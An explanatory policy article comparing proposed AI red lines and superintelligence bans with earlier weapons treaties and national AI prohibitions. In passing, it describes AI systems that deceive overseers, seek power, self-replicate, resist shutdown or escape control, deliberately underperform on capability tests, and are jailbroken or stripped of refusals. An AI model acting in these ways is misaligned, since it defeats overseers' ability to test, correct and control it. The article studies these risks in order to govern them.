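# AI red lines and superintelligence bans: whether forbidden outcomes can be defined, measured and enforced

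## The three calls and what each one asks for

An AI red line is a limit on what artificial intelligence (AI) systems may do, or what people may do with them, that its supporters want to hold under all circumstances. Supporters compare such limits with the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. They want governments to agree on the lines together because a company facing a ban in one country could move to another. A ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, is a similar limit, but it would prevent a whole class of systems from being built.

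The three main public appeals are a list of red lines that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024, the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, and the Statement on Superintelligence, which followed a month later. None has legal force. They differ on what they would forbid, at what point and for how long, so anyone who wants to turn one into a rule, or to judge whether a government has already done so, has to start with its wording.

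### Forbidding a result or limiting an ingredient

A landlord who wants quiet nights can forbid tenants to disturb the neighbours, or forbid them to have more than ten guests after eleven o'clock. The ban on disturbance covers exactly what the landlord cares about, whatever the source of the noise, but somebody has to decide what counts as a disturbance, usually after the neighbours have lost sleep. Anyone can check the guest limit by counting the guests, but it forbids a quiet gathering of eleven and allows a tenant to play the trumpet alone.

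AI policy has two kinds of rule. An outcome-defined rule forbids a capability, a behaviour or a result, whatever produces it. An input-defined rule limits a countable input to a technology, as the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s tried to do with warheads and missiles. For AI, that input is usually the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and in the United States Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds at 10<sup>26</sup>. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats both figures as proxies, meaning measurable substitutes for the capability that worries regulators.

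Choosing between limits on training computation and limits on capability involves a trade-off, which Finke (2026) describes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumes a treaty that caps training computation, modelled on the draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which describes many of its numbers as a "best guess". Finke points out that such a cap would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models below the cap. Limits on capability could in principle target the danger directly, without a proxy. But nobody has yet written a specification of capability levels that holds up against people trying to get round it, so Finke prefers limits that inspectors can verify.

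All three calls nonetheless define their prohibitions by outcomes, so two terms need defining. A capability is something a system can do when competently prompted, equipped and tuned, whether or not it normally does. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent still has the capability if a skilled user can get the explanation out of it. A threshold is the measured level at which a red line counts as crossed. The AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use such thresholds in their internal safety policies, where reaching one triggers stricter security and controls on release.

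A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes specialised models and the agents that developers build on them. It defines the frontier by capability and sets no numerical threshold for model size or training computation. The frontier's boundary shifts as the technology improves and as developers give models new tools and permissions. A law that applies to "frontier models" will therefore cover different systems from one year to the next, even if nobody amends it.

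### The Beijing statement of March 2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, convened the first in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The second took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and on the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" for it.

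The text that came out of the meeting, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), contains five lines:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system must not have the ability to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
- Power seeking: a system must not take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence".
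- Assisting weapon development: a system must not "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: a system must not have the ability to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: a system must not have the ability to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other lines.

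The lines forbid different kinds of things. Those on replication, cyberattack and deception concern abilities, so a system could cross them in a laboratory without ever having done harm. The power-seeking line concerns conduct. The weapons line concerns what specialists call uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using the tools they would otherwise have. Measuring uplift takes an experiment with human participants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study as one that compares how people perform a task with an AI model and with a baseline such as internet access alone.

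Even the organisers blurred these distinctions. They announced that the scientists were calling for a prohibition on developing systems that *can* seek power, a much stricter rule than the one the scientists signed. The announced rule would forbid a system that could seek power but never did, which the statement would allow. The statement also has lines that depend entirely on "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently", and it gives no figure for any of these words.

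About half of the scientists' text is a roadmap for enforcing the list. They wanted governments to immediately start domestic registers of AI models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds", so that each state could see the most advanced systems within its borders and stop the distribution of dangerous ones. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements. An international audit would determine whether a country's rules met the global standard, and access to world markets would depend on the result. Multilateral institutions would govern the development of the most general systems.

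The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly, through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. They wanted methods for measuring each line to exist before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing it. They also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The register's trigger may be computation, so the earliest of the three calls already relies on an input to identify the systems to which its forbidden outcomes apply.

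The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* series lists 25 people on its own page as signatories of the Beijing text. They include Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang, the Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying. Three came from Chinese AI companies: the chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI, and the head of research at ByteDance.

The group called its list non-exhaustive and promised to build on it at later meetings. In Shanghai in July 2025, it asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The 2026 London declaration is narrower. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), it calls on states to work together to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse by protecting critical infrastructure, hardening the safeguards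 on frontier models and building the capacity to evaluate them.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025

Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call on 22 September 2025 at the United Nations high-level meeting for the organisation's eightieth anniversary. According to the launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the call had 20 partners and three organisers: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, which Russell founded. CeSIA and The Future Society now manage the campaign.

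It asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, to ensure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", and to do so "by the end of 2026". The lines should also be clear and verifiable, and should build on existing international frameworks and AI companies' voluntary commitments.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines deliberately contains no list of red lines. Its organisers write on their website that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", and that scientists and diplomats will have to settle the definitions. This helps explain how one page could gather such varied signatures. It also means no government can comply with the Global Call by copying it into law.

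The organisers offer ten illustrations. Six concern uses, meaning what people and organisations may do with AI: nuclear command and control, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonation of humans, harm to children, and mass manipulation. The other four concern "behaviors": cyberattack, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and operation beyond the reach of an off switch. The organisers define these as "what the AI systems can do", which is a capability in the sense given above. A drafter has to choose between the two, because a model that could plan an attack on a power grid but always refuses to would violate a ban on the capability but not a ban on the behaviour. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) uses safer vocabulary, listing use cases, behaviours and capabilities as three separate things for which red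 lines can set thresholds.

Most national prohibitions so far are on uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 90 prohibitions on a use, 24 on a capability and 13 on an outcome.

The four behaviour examples also apply at different stages. The cyber example would ban the "uncontrolled release" of attack software, and the weapons example would ban deployment. The self-replication example would ban both development and deployment, and the shutdown example only development. The Global Call's organisers credit their self-replication example to the consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but the Beijing text requires human "approval and assistance", while the Global Call requires only "explicit human authorization". A system that could copy itself unaided once a person gave permission would therefore cross the Beijing line but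 not the Global Call's. The Global Call also covers only *significant* self-improvement, a qualifier absent from the Beijing text.

The organisers outline an enforcement system built on a binding treaty and national regulators with powers to license systems, order safety audits and punish violations. A technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance. They call for a working, enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but the route they describe would by then have produced only a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. A government could therefore count as having answered the call when talks had barely begun. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that on 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres was asking member states to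 develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year.

More than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations had signed at the launch, among them ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By July 2026 the site listed more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations. Several signatories work at companies that any agreement would bind, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The organisers held six workshops in the months after the launch and report that the same six concerns came up independently at each: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; AI-driven cyberattacks; weapons that select and kill people on their own; systems that escape human control; manipulation of whole populations; and harm to children. The participants had accepted an invitation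 to discuss red lines, and agreeing on these subjects is far short of agreeing on where any line should run.

### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It is the shortest of the three texts, at one sentence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in".

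The sentence does not define superintelligence. A short preamble says many AI companies aim to build it in the coming decade, and describes it as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it more loosely as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". (The announcement now carries a later date and its press contact's name.) Its definition drops "significantly" and requires fewer tasks, so a system could meet it years before it met the preamble's.

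The actor Stephen Fry, a signatory, went further in the same announcement, saying that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. By that definition, nobody could ever satisfy the first condition, so the ban would be permanent.

The signatories also disagree about what kind of measure they signed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said experts "want to ban" superintelligence. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took the statement to mean that under present conditions nobody should be allowed to do anything with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. His version is the closest of these to an operative rule,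 and it replaces the problem of recognising a superintelligence with that of estimating in advance how likely a particular training run is to produce one.

The prohibition is "not lifted before" its two conditions are met, so both are necessary, but governments could keep it in force even after both were met. The scientists must agree that development *will* be safe, which is as much a forecast of how particular companies and states will behave as a finding about technology. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a later text that the institute endorsed in March 2026 with trade unions, religious groups and others, repeats the prohibition but softens this condition, requiring consensus that superintelligence *can* be developed safely. The declaration, whose text appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, adds a rule against designing systems that can replicate themselves,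 improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown, with no exception for human approval.

Prohibitions rarely include criteria for ending them. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that specified when the whole treaty should end. Most of their exit rules cover how a dissatisfied state may leave. He also shows why scientific consensus is hard to use as a test for ending a ban. Governments could appoint a council of experts, but they would have to decide whether to ask it to forecast catastrophe or to assess a list of technical problems. They might then weigh the risks differently from the council, and they would know when they signed that its judgement could bind them.

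Public buy-in is easier to measure, though the signatories do not specify which public has to give it, or how. In a US poll that the institute published with the Statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" seems to rest on the second figure, which is about regulation in general. If a poll is used to decide when a ban ends, the wording of its questions will matter as much as that of the law.

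The Statement drew by far the most signatures. It had over 15,000 on the day of its release and almost 65,000 by the end of October 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. On 26 July 2026 it had 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Most signatories are members of the public. The prominent signatories span an unusually wide range of American politics, from Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Yao have signed all three calls.

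The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* contrasts the Statement with the institute's own 2023 letter, which called for a pause in AI training with a clear time frame. The Statement is less precise but drew a far broader coalition. Critics immediately complained that it didn't detail how to carry out a ban, while defenders valued it as a statement of consensus that could lead to detailed policy.

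### The terms side by side

| Call | What it forbids | At what stage | For how long | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Beijing statement, March 2024 | Systems able to replicate or improve themselves without human approval and assistance, to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks alone, or to deceive overseers consistently; undue power seeking; substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | Development and deployment | No end date; the signatories planned to add lines | How much is "undue", "substantial", "serious" or "consistent"; the size of model or training run that governments should register |
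| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Nothing specific; ten illustrations of uses and behaviours that an agreement could prohibit | Varies by illustration: development, release, deployment or use | Permanently, once states agree; agreement due by the end of 2026 | Which lines to adopt, their thresholds, and whether opening negotiations would meet the deadline |
| Future of Life Institute Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Development | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, at the earliest | The test for superintelligence; which work counts as developing it; who declares a consensus; which public must agree |

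## How earlier bans defined what they forbade

The three AI calls leave open what counts as a violation and who has to prove one. Diplomats and campaigners have had to answer both questions before. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s chose to restrict things that satellites and inspectors could count. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers define what they forbid by its purpose or effect, as most AI red lines would.

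### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher studying for a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in April 1980. American peace groups already wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons, even if the Soviet Union did not. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the halt bound the Soviet Union too, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She wanted a goal that was "simple, effective and bilateral", as she put it in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

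The slogan was a halt to testing, production and deployment. Forsberg's fuller version of 1982, which the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* summarises, lists what would stop:

- production of uranium-235 and plutonium for weapons
- nuclear tests
- fabrication and assembly of warheads
- testing, production and deployment of missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads
- testing, production and deployment of new types of aircraft, or additional aircraft, designed primarily to deliver nuclear weapons

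Each side could repair what it had, and could replace submarines one for one if the new ones carried only existing missiles.

Nearly everything on the list left large physical traces. Plants that make plutonium or enrich uranium are hard to hide, and American intelligence already watched the Soviet ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Verification of a Freeze* (1982) cites testimony from US defence intelligence officials, who had identified 134 major final assembly plants for Soviet weapons and more than 3,500 installations supplying them. A new missile design needed 20 to 30 test firings, which radars, satellites and listening posts could follow. To distinguish a new missile from a repaired old one, the Federation proposed that the two governments agree on percentage changes in size and performance beyond which a missile would count as new.

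Forsberg also argued, in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, that a complete halt would be easier to check than a partial one. Inspectors have to count missiles if a treaty allows a hundred a year, but if it allows none, a single working production line is evidence of a violation.

Opponents still disputed that a freeze could be verified. The Reagan administration held that even very intrusive inspections would give little confidence that nobody was fabricating warheads, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called verification "highly difficult, if not impossible" in *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982). Some analysts who had defended earlier arms treaties as verifiable partly agreed, because they thought neither side would accept sufficiently intrusive inspections. The Federation of American Scientists also published the objection that either side could add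 to its arsenal without producing more weapons material, since many tens of tons were already in store.

The hardest items were those the freeze defined by purpose. The same tactical aircraft can carry conventional or nuclear bombs, so counting aircraft doesn't settle how many are nuclear weapons. The negotiators of SALT II, a 1979 US–Soviet treaty, had faced the same problem with bombers that also flew reconnaissance missions. They required visible differences between the versions, related to what each could do. According to the National Academies, many analysts doubted that this would work for tactical aircraft or cruise missiles.

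Much of the argument was about how much proof is enough. Harold Brown, a former US defense secretary quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, observed that American officials called their monitoring "low confidence" if it had less than an even chance of catching a violation. A Soviet planner considering cheating would probably find the same odds too risky. Supporters added that cheating would gain little, because each side had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads and a few dozen more built in secret would hardly change the balance. The administration set a stricter standard, and better satellites alone could not have settled that disagreement.

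Nobody knows how well a nuclear freeze would have held, because the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to one. American voters approved the proposal in 25 of 28 state and local ballots in November 1982. The House of Representatives passed a version in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, after so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. When the campaign then asked Congress to cut off money for specific tests and missiles, it lost supporters there, because members could no longer back the freeze and still vote for the MX missile. The AI calls have so far gathered signatures for broad demands, not for restrictions this specific.

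### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by effect and purpose. According to the definitions published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it was made. Every such chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

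The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. A waterworks may therefore store tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine in an artillery shell is a chemical weapon. A laboratory may keep a little nerve agent to test gas masks, but a hundred tonnes would be far more than that purpose requires. The quantity rule lets inspectors infer intentions, which are hard to prove, from amounts they can measure. The definition also covers poisons invented after the treaty was signed.

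Three schedules of named chemicals accompany this broad rule. They serve only to identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures". A poison that appears on no schedule is still illegal as a weapon, but states need not routinely report it by name. The definitions also contain figures that an inspector can apply. A plant that could make less than one tonne a year of the most dangerous chemicals does not count as a chemical weapons production facility. The same is true of a declared and inspected plant where such a chemical is an unavoidable by-product and makes up no more than 3% of the output. "Production capacity" is also defined, normally as the figure on the plant's nameplate.

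The burden falls first on governments, which must submit declarations within 30 days of the convention's entry into force for them, according to *Information About the Convention*, from India's national authority (NACWC). The treaty text reproduced by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament also requires them to destroy their production facilities. Inspectors then compare each declaration with what they find. They need to show only the identity and quantity of a scheduled chemical, but someone has to make a case about the purpose of an unscheduled one.

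The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines point out that the OPCW has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That figure covers only what states declared. OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force dropped chlorine, which is on no schedule, on Syrian towns after the country joined in 2013. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not on the schedules either. The general purpose criterion did not prevent these attacks, but it made them illegal even though the schedules did not cover the chemicals used. Member states added Novichok agents to the schedules in 2019.

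### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar purpose test. States may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective, medical or other peaceful purposes. But the treaty has no lists of controlled agents, no compulsory declarations and no inspectorate. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto an investigation.

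The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, signed it, and then expanded its biological weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant, and Moscow admitted the violation only in 1992. The convention does show that rivals can agree despite mutual distrust, which is why the Global Call's organisers cite it, but the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale for some fifteen years.

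It is less clear that inspectors would have prevented this. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a vial of seed culture can regrow a stockpile within weeks. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits, arguing that these measures would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets. So the convention lacks inspectors partly because biology is hard to inspect, and that difficulty may explain some of the failure that people attribute to the lack of inspectors.

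### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 a conference in Vienna banned blinding laser weapons. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), this was the first time since 1868 that states had prohibited a weapon before anyone used it on the battlefield. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross who took part in the talks, describes how a ban on a result became a ban on a kind of design.

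Early drafts of the ban on blinding laser weapons defined what was forbidden by the injury. Sweden proposed to forbid using lasers against people with "the intention or expected result of seriously damaging the eyesight of persons". The Red Cross draft began, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". But armies use lasers every day to measure distances and mark targets, and these can blind people by accident. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers doing ordinary work would face war crimes charges. The delegates therefore banned laser weapons designed to blind, excluded blinding as a side effect of legitimate laser use, and required governments to take precautions, such as training their troops.

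The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is a weapon's only purpose in combat or one of several. The drafters spelled out the second case because delegates disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The Americans thought it covered weapons that had blinding as one of several functions. The French took it to mean "exclusively", which would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by adding a second function, and the British preferred "primarily". The Red Cross persuaded the conference to write the American reading into the text.

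Delegates also had trouble setting the threshold for blindness. The protocol counts a loss of sight as seriously disabling if the victim's visual acuity is below 20/200, meaning that the person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. The Americans had proposed 20/400. Doswald-Beck reports that a leading specialist on laser injuries told delegates that neither figure suited the purpose. Acuity scores came out of work on cataracts and measure blur, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. He recommended describing what the victim can no longer do. Several delegations insisted on a number to establish violations, and one added that its weapons designers needed one too. The protocol includes both a description and the 20/200 figure, which delegates kept because it was the only internationally recognised measure.

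Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it, so the protocol covers only use and transfer. Austria proposed an article obliging states to consult one another about compliance, but it was also dropped, mostly for lack of time. Anyone alleging a violation must therefore prove what the weapon's designers intended, without help from an inspectorate.

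How hard that is depends on what the manufacturer says about the weapon. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was selling a portable laser and promising in a leaflet that it would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. An American rifle-mounted laser could blind people up to a kilometre away, but its maker described it as a device for detecting and jamming optical equipment. The leaflet alone would have been strong evidence against Norinco's laser, while the case against the American one would have needed an argument about its design. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* noted that the wording still allowed lasers aimed at optical equipment. Doswald-Beck replies that a laser fired at binoculars leaves the binoculars unharmed and blinds the person holding them, so nobody could honestly call the injury incidental.

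The ban started well. The US Army cancelled its rifle laser during the conference, and Norinco appeared to have withdrawn its product. Trouble came later from "dazzlers", which their makers design to disorient people without lasting harm. Drollette (2014) judged that the world was moving closer to blinding weapons despite the protocol, because an accident or a modest modification might make a dazzler cause permanent injury. Doswald-Beck had already noted that any laser that can blind temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. A definition based on design purpose does not cover a dangerous device whose stated purpose is harmless.

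### What carries over to AI

These cases suggest that a broad prohibition works best alongside a list of countable items and an inspectorate. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want a treaty built the same way. The best evidence for this design is the contrast between the chemical and biological conventions, which have nearly the same purpose test but very different records. But this is only one pair, and the chemical convention had the advantage of coming after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow both wanted to get rid of their chemical weapons. The laser protocol worked well at first without an inspectorate, probably because armies were giving up a weapon they had barely begun to buy. AI developers would be giving up much more than those armies did.

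Drafters who want to copy the chemical model for AI first need something to put on the list. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the idea of intolerable AI risks partly to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. They also explain that methods from older industries transfer badly because nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. Nobody can write a comparable list for frontier AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended settings. Training computation is the obvious thing to count instead, but it is only a proxy.

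A purpose test also works less well for AI. Developers rarely set out to build a model that can deceive its overseers or help make a nerve agent. Such abilities can emerge from general training, so a ban on systems "specifically designed" for them would miss most of the systems that worry the scientists who signed the Beijing statement. The quantity rule has no clear equivalent, because a general-purpose model has so many legitimate uses that almost any level of ability is consistent with one of them.

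Small violations would also matter more under a ban on superintelligence. Supporters of the freeze could accept imperfect monitoring because a few extra warheads would have mattered little when tens of thousands already existed. A superintelligence ban would have no margin for error if, as its supporters fear, the first system built could escape human control.

A laboratory can test a sample from a tank and establish that the tank holds no sarin. No equivalent test exists for an AI model, so testers have to infer its abilities from how it performs on the tasks they set. A working attack designed by the model proves that it can design one, but if it fails, the testers may have chosen the wrong prompts or tools, or the model may have held back. An AI inspectorate would therefore find it easier to prove that a model had crossed a line than that it had not, yet the Beijing statement would require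 developers to prove that their models had not.

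## Choosing what to forbid and how precisely to say it

The drafter of a ban makes two decisions that affect what a developer or an inspector has to prove. The first is whether to forbid something people do with AI, something the system does, or something the system is able to do. The second is how precisely to describe what is forbidden.

### A use, a behaviour or a capability

A government that wants to limit AI surveillance could ban a use, a behaviour or a capability. A ban on a use could forbid the police to track people through a city with face recognition. The police could still have software able to do this, but they would break the law if they used it that way. A ban on a behaviour could require that an AI assistant never watch people through their webcams, even when doing so would help with a reasonable request from its owner. The developer would then have to build an assistant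 that refuses. A ban on a capability could forbid any system that can pick a face out of a crowd, which would also outlaw software that finds a lost child in a railway station.

The webcam example comes from *AI red lines*, a March 2025 World Economic Forum article by Stuart Russell and eight other members of the Forum's council on the future of AI. They expect governments to punish forbidden uses after the fact, as with most human misconduct, and to control AI systems' behaviour partly through requirements that developers meet before release.

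The Global Call for AI Red Lines also divides its examples into uses and behaviours. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, uses impersonation to show how one danger can lead to either kind of rule. A ban on the use forbids people from directing a system to mimic someone, while a ban on the behaviour requires that the system never claim to be human, whoever asks, even when faced with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training.

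That last requirement brings a ban on behaviour close to a ban on capability. If the system must refuse no matter how the request is worded, a single prompt that works is a violation, and testers looking for a hidden capability search for the same kind of prompt. The difference between the two bans matters again when somebody steals a model, or downloads one that its developer has published, and removes the refusals. The model then produces the forbidden behaviour because it already had the capability.

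The Global Call's organisers don't always keep to their own headings. They list mass manipulation as a use, but their example covers only systems that persuade better than human experts and are used on large populations at once, so a prosecutor would have to prove both a capability and a use. Their example on children's safety includes a duty to assess how a product affects children's rights, which is not a prohibition. On nuclear weapons, they would forbid governments to delegate launch decisions to AI, a principle that the United States and China have already accepted. According to The Future Society, participants in one of the campaign's workshops discussed banning any AI system that could trigger a launch by itself. A general-purpose agent that could operate launch software if somebody connected it would be legal under the Global Call's example, but could be illegal under the ban discussed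 at the workshop.

The campaign's workshops had six concerns in common. A rule could address each of them through uses, behaviours or capabilities, so the drafter still has to choose among these. The list of concerns also varies between accounts. The Future Society's account of the December 2025 London workshop, which 76 experts from 16 countries attended, has seven domains. It merges manipulation with children's safety, and adds AI control of critical infrastructure as one domain and human rights and justice as another.

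### What governments have banned so far

For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Josephine Schwab and colleagues looked for existing prohibitions in the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and pending bills. They kept 101 documents that define general-purpose AI or respond to risks specific to it, and recorded what each relevant section requires, whom it applies to and what legal force it has. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

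The researchers sorted prohibitions by whether they target a use, a capability or an outcome (a specified harm, regardless of the system's design or the user's intent). They rejected the campaigners' division into uses and behaviours because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate what people and companies do, so nearly every law would have fallen into the same category. Each of the three categories also requires a different kind of enforcement. Regulators can test for a capability before release, police a use by monitoring conduct, and address an outcome through incident reports and liability.

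| Object of the prohibition | Number found | Share in binding law | Share naming a way to detect breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 90 | About half | About half |
| Capability | 24 | A fifth | Two fifths |
| Outcome | 13 | Not broken out | Not broken out |

Capability bans are therefore less common than bans on uses, and legally weaker. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India issued 19 of the 24 capability bans, and all three mostly write their prohibitions with "should", which creates no real obligation. Only one prohibition in the collection concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None concerns offensive cyber capability or sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

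Schwab and colleagues conclude that national practice provides little basis for an international agreement, because the law mostly covers uses while the debate on red lines is mostly about capabilities. That contrast fits the Beijing statement better than the Global Call, six of whose ten examples are uses. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build nearly all the most capable models. It also excludes defence and national security, where any rules on autonomous weapons would probably appear. The researchers made one record per section of a document, so the counts measure how much governments have written and are a poor guide to how strict the rules are. One of the five authors works for The Future Society, which helps to run the Global Call. Still, binding law contains roughly 45 prohibitions on uses and about five on capabilities, an imbalance too large for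 a few misclassified sections to reverse.

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known bans on uses. It forbids social scoring, the scraping of facial images, the use of biometric data to infer such things as political opinions, some live identification of people in public places, and AI that manipulates people subliminally or exploits their vulnerabilities. The same face-matching software can be lawful at a passport gate but unlawful on a street camera. About 90% of the EU prohibitions in the study are conditional. The ban on live identification, for instance, has an exception for police searches for missing people.

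There are principled arguments for bans like these, which target uses of AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators choose their targets by the applications and consequences of AI, and let technical properties decide the level of scrutiny only in narrow circumstances. Rules then suit the setting in which people rely on a system, and don't go out of date when engineers change how they build it. Regulators can also use powers they already have. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that enforcing existing law after the event should remain the main way to police illegal conduct that AI makes possible. But many so-called use-based regimes, it adds, impose duties in advance in practice, so a ban on uses is not necessarily a light burden.

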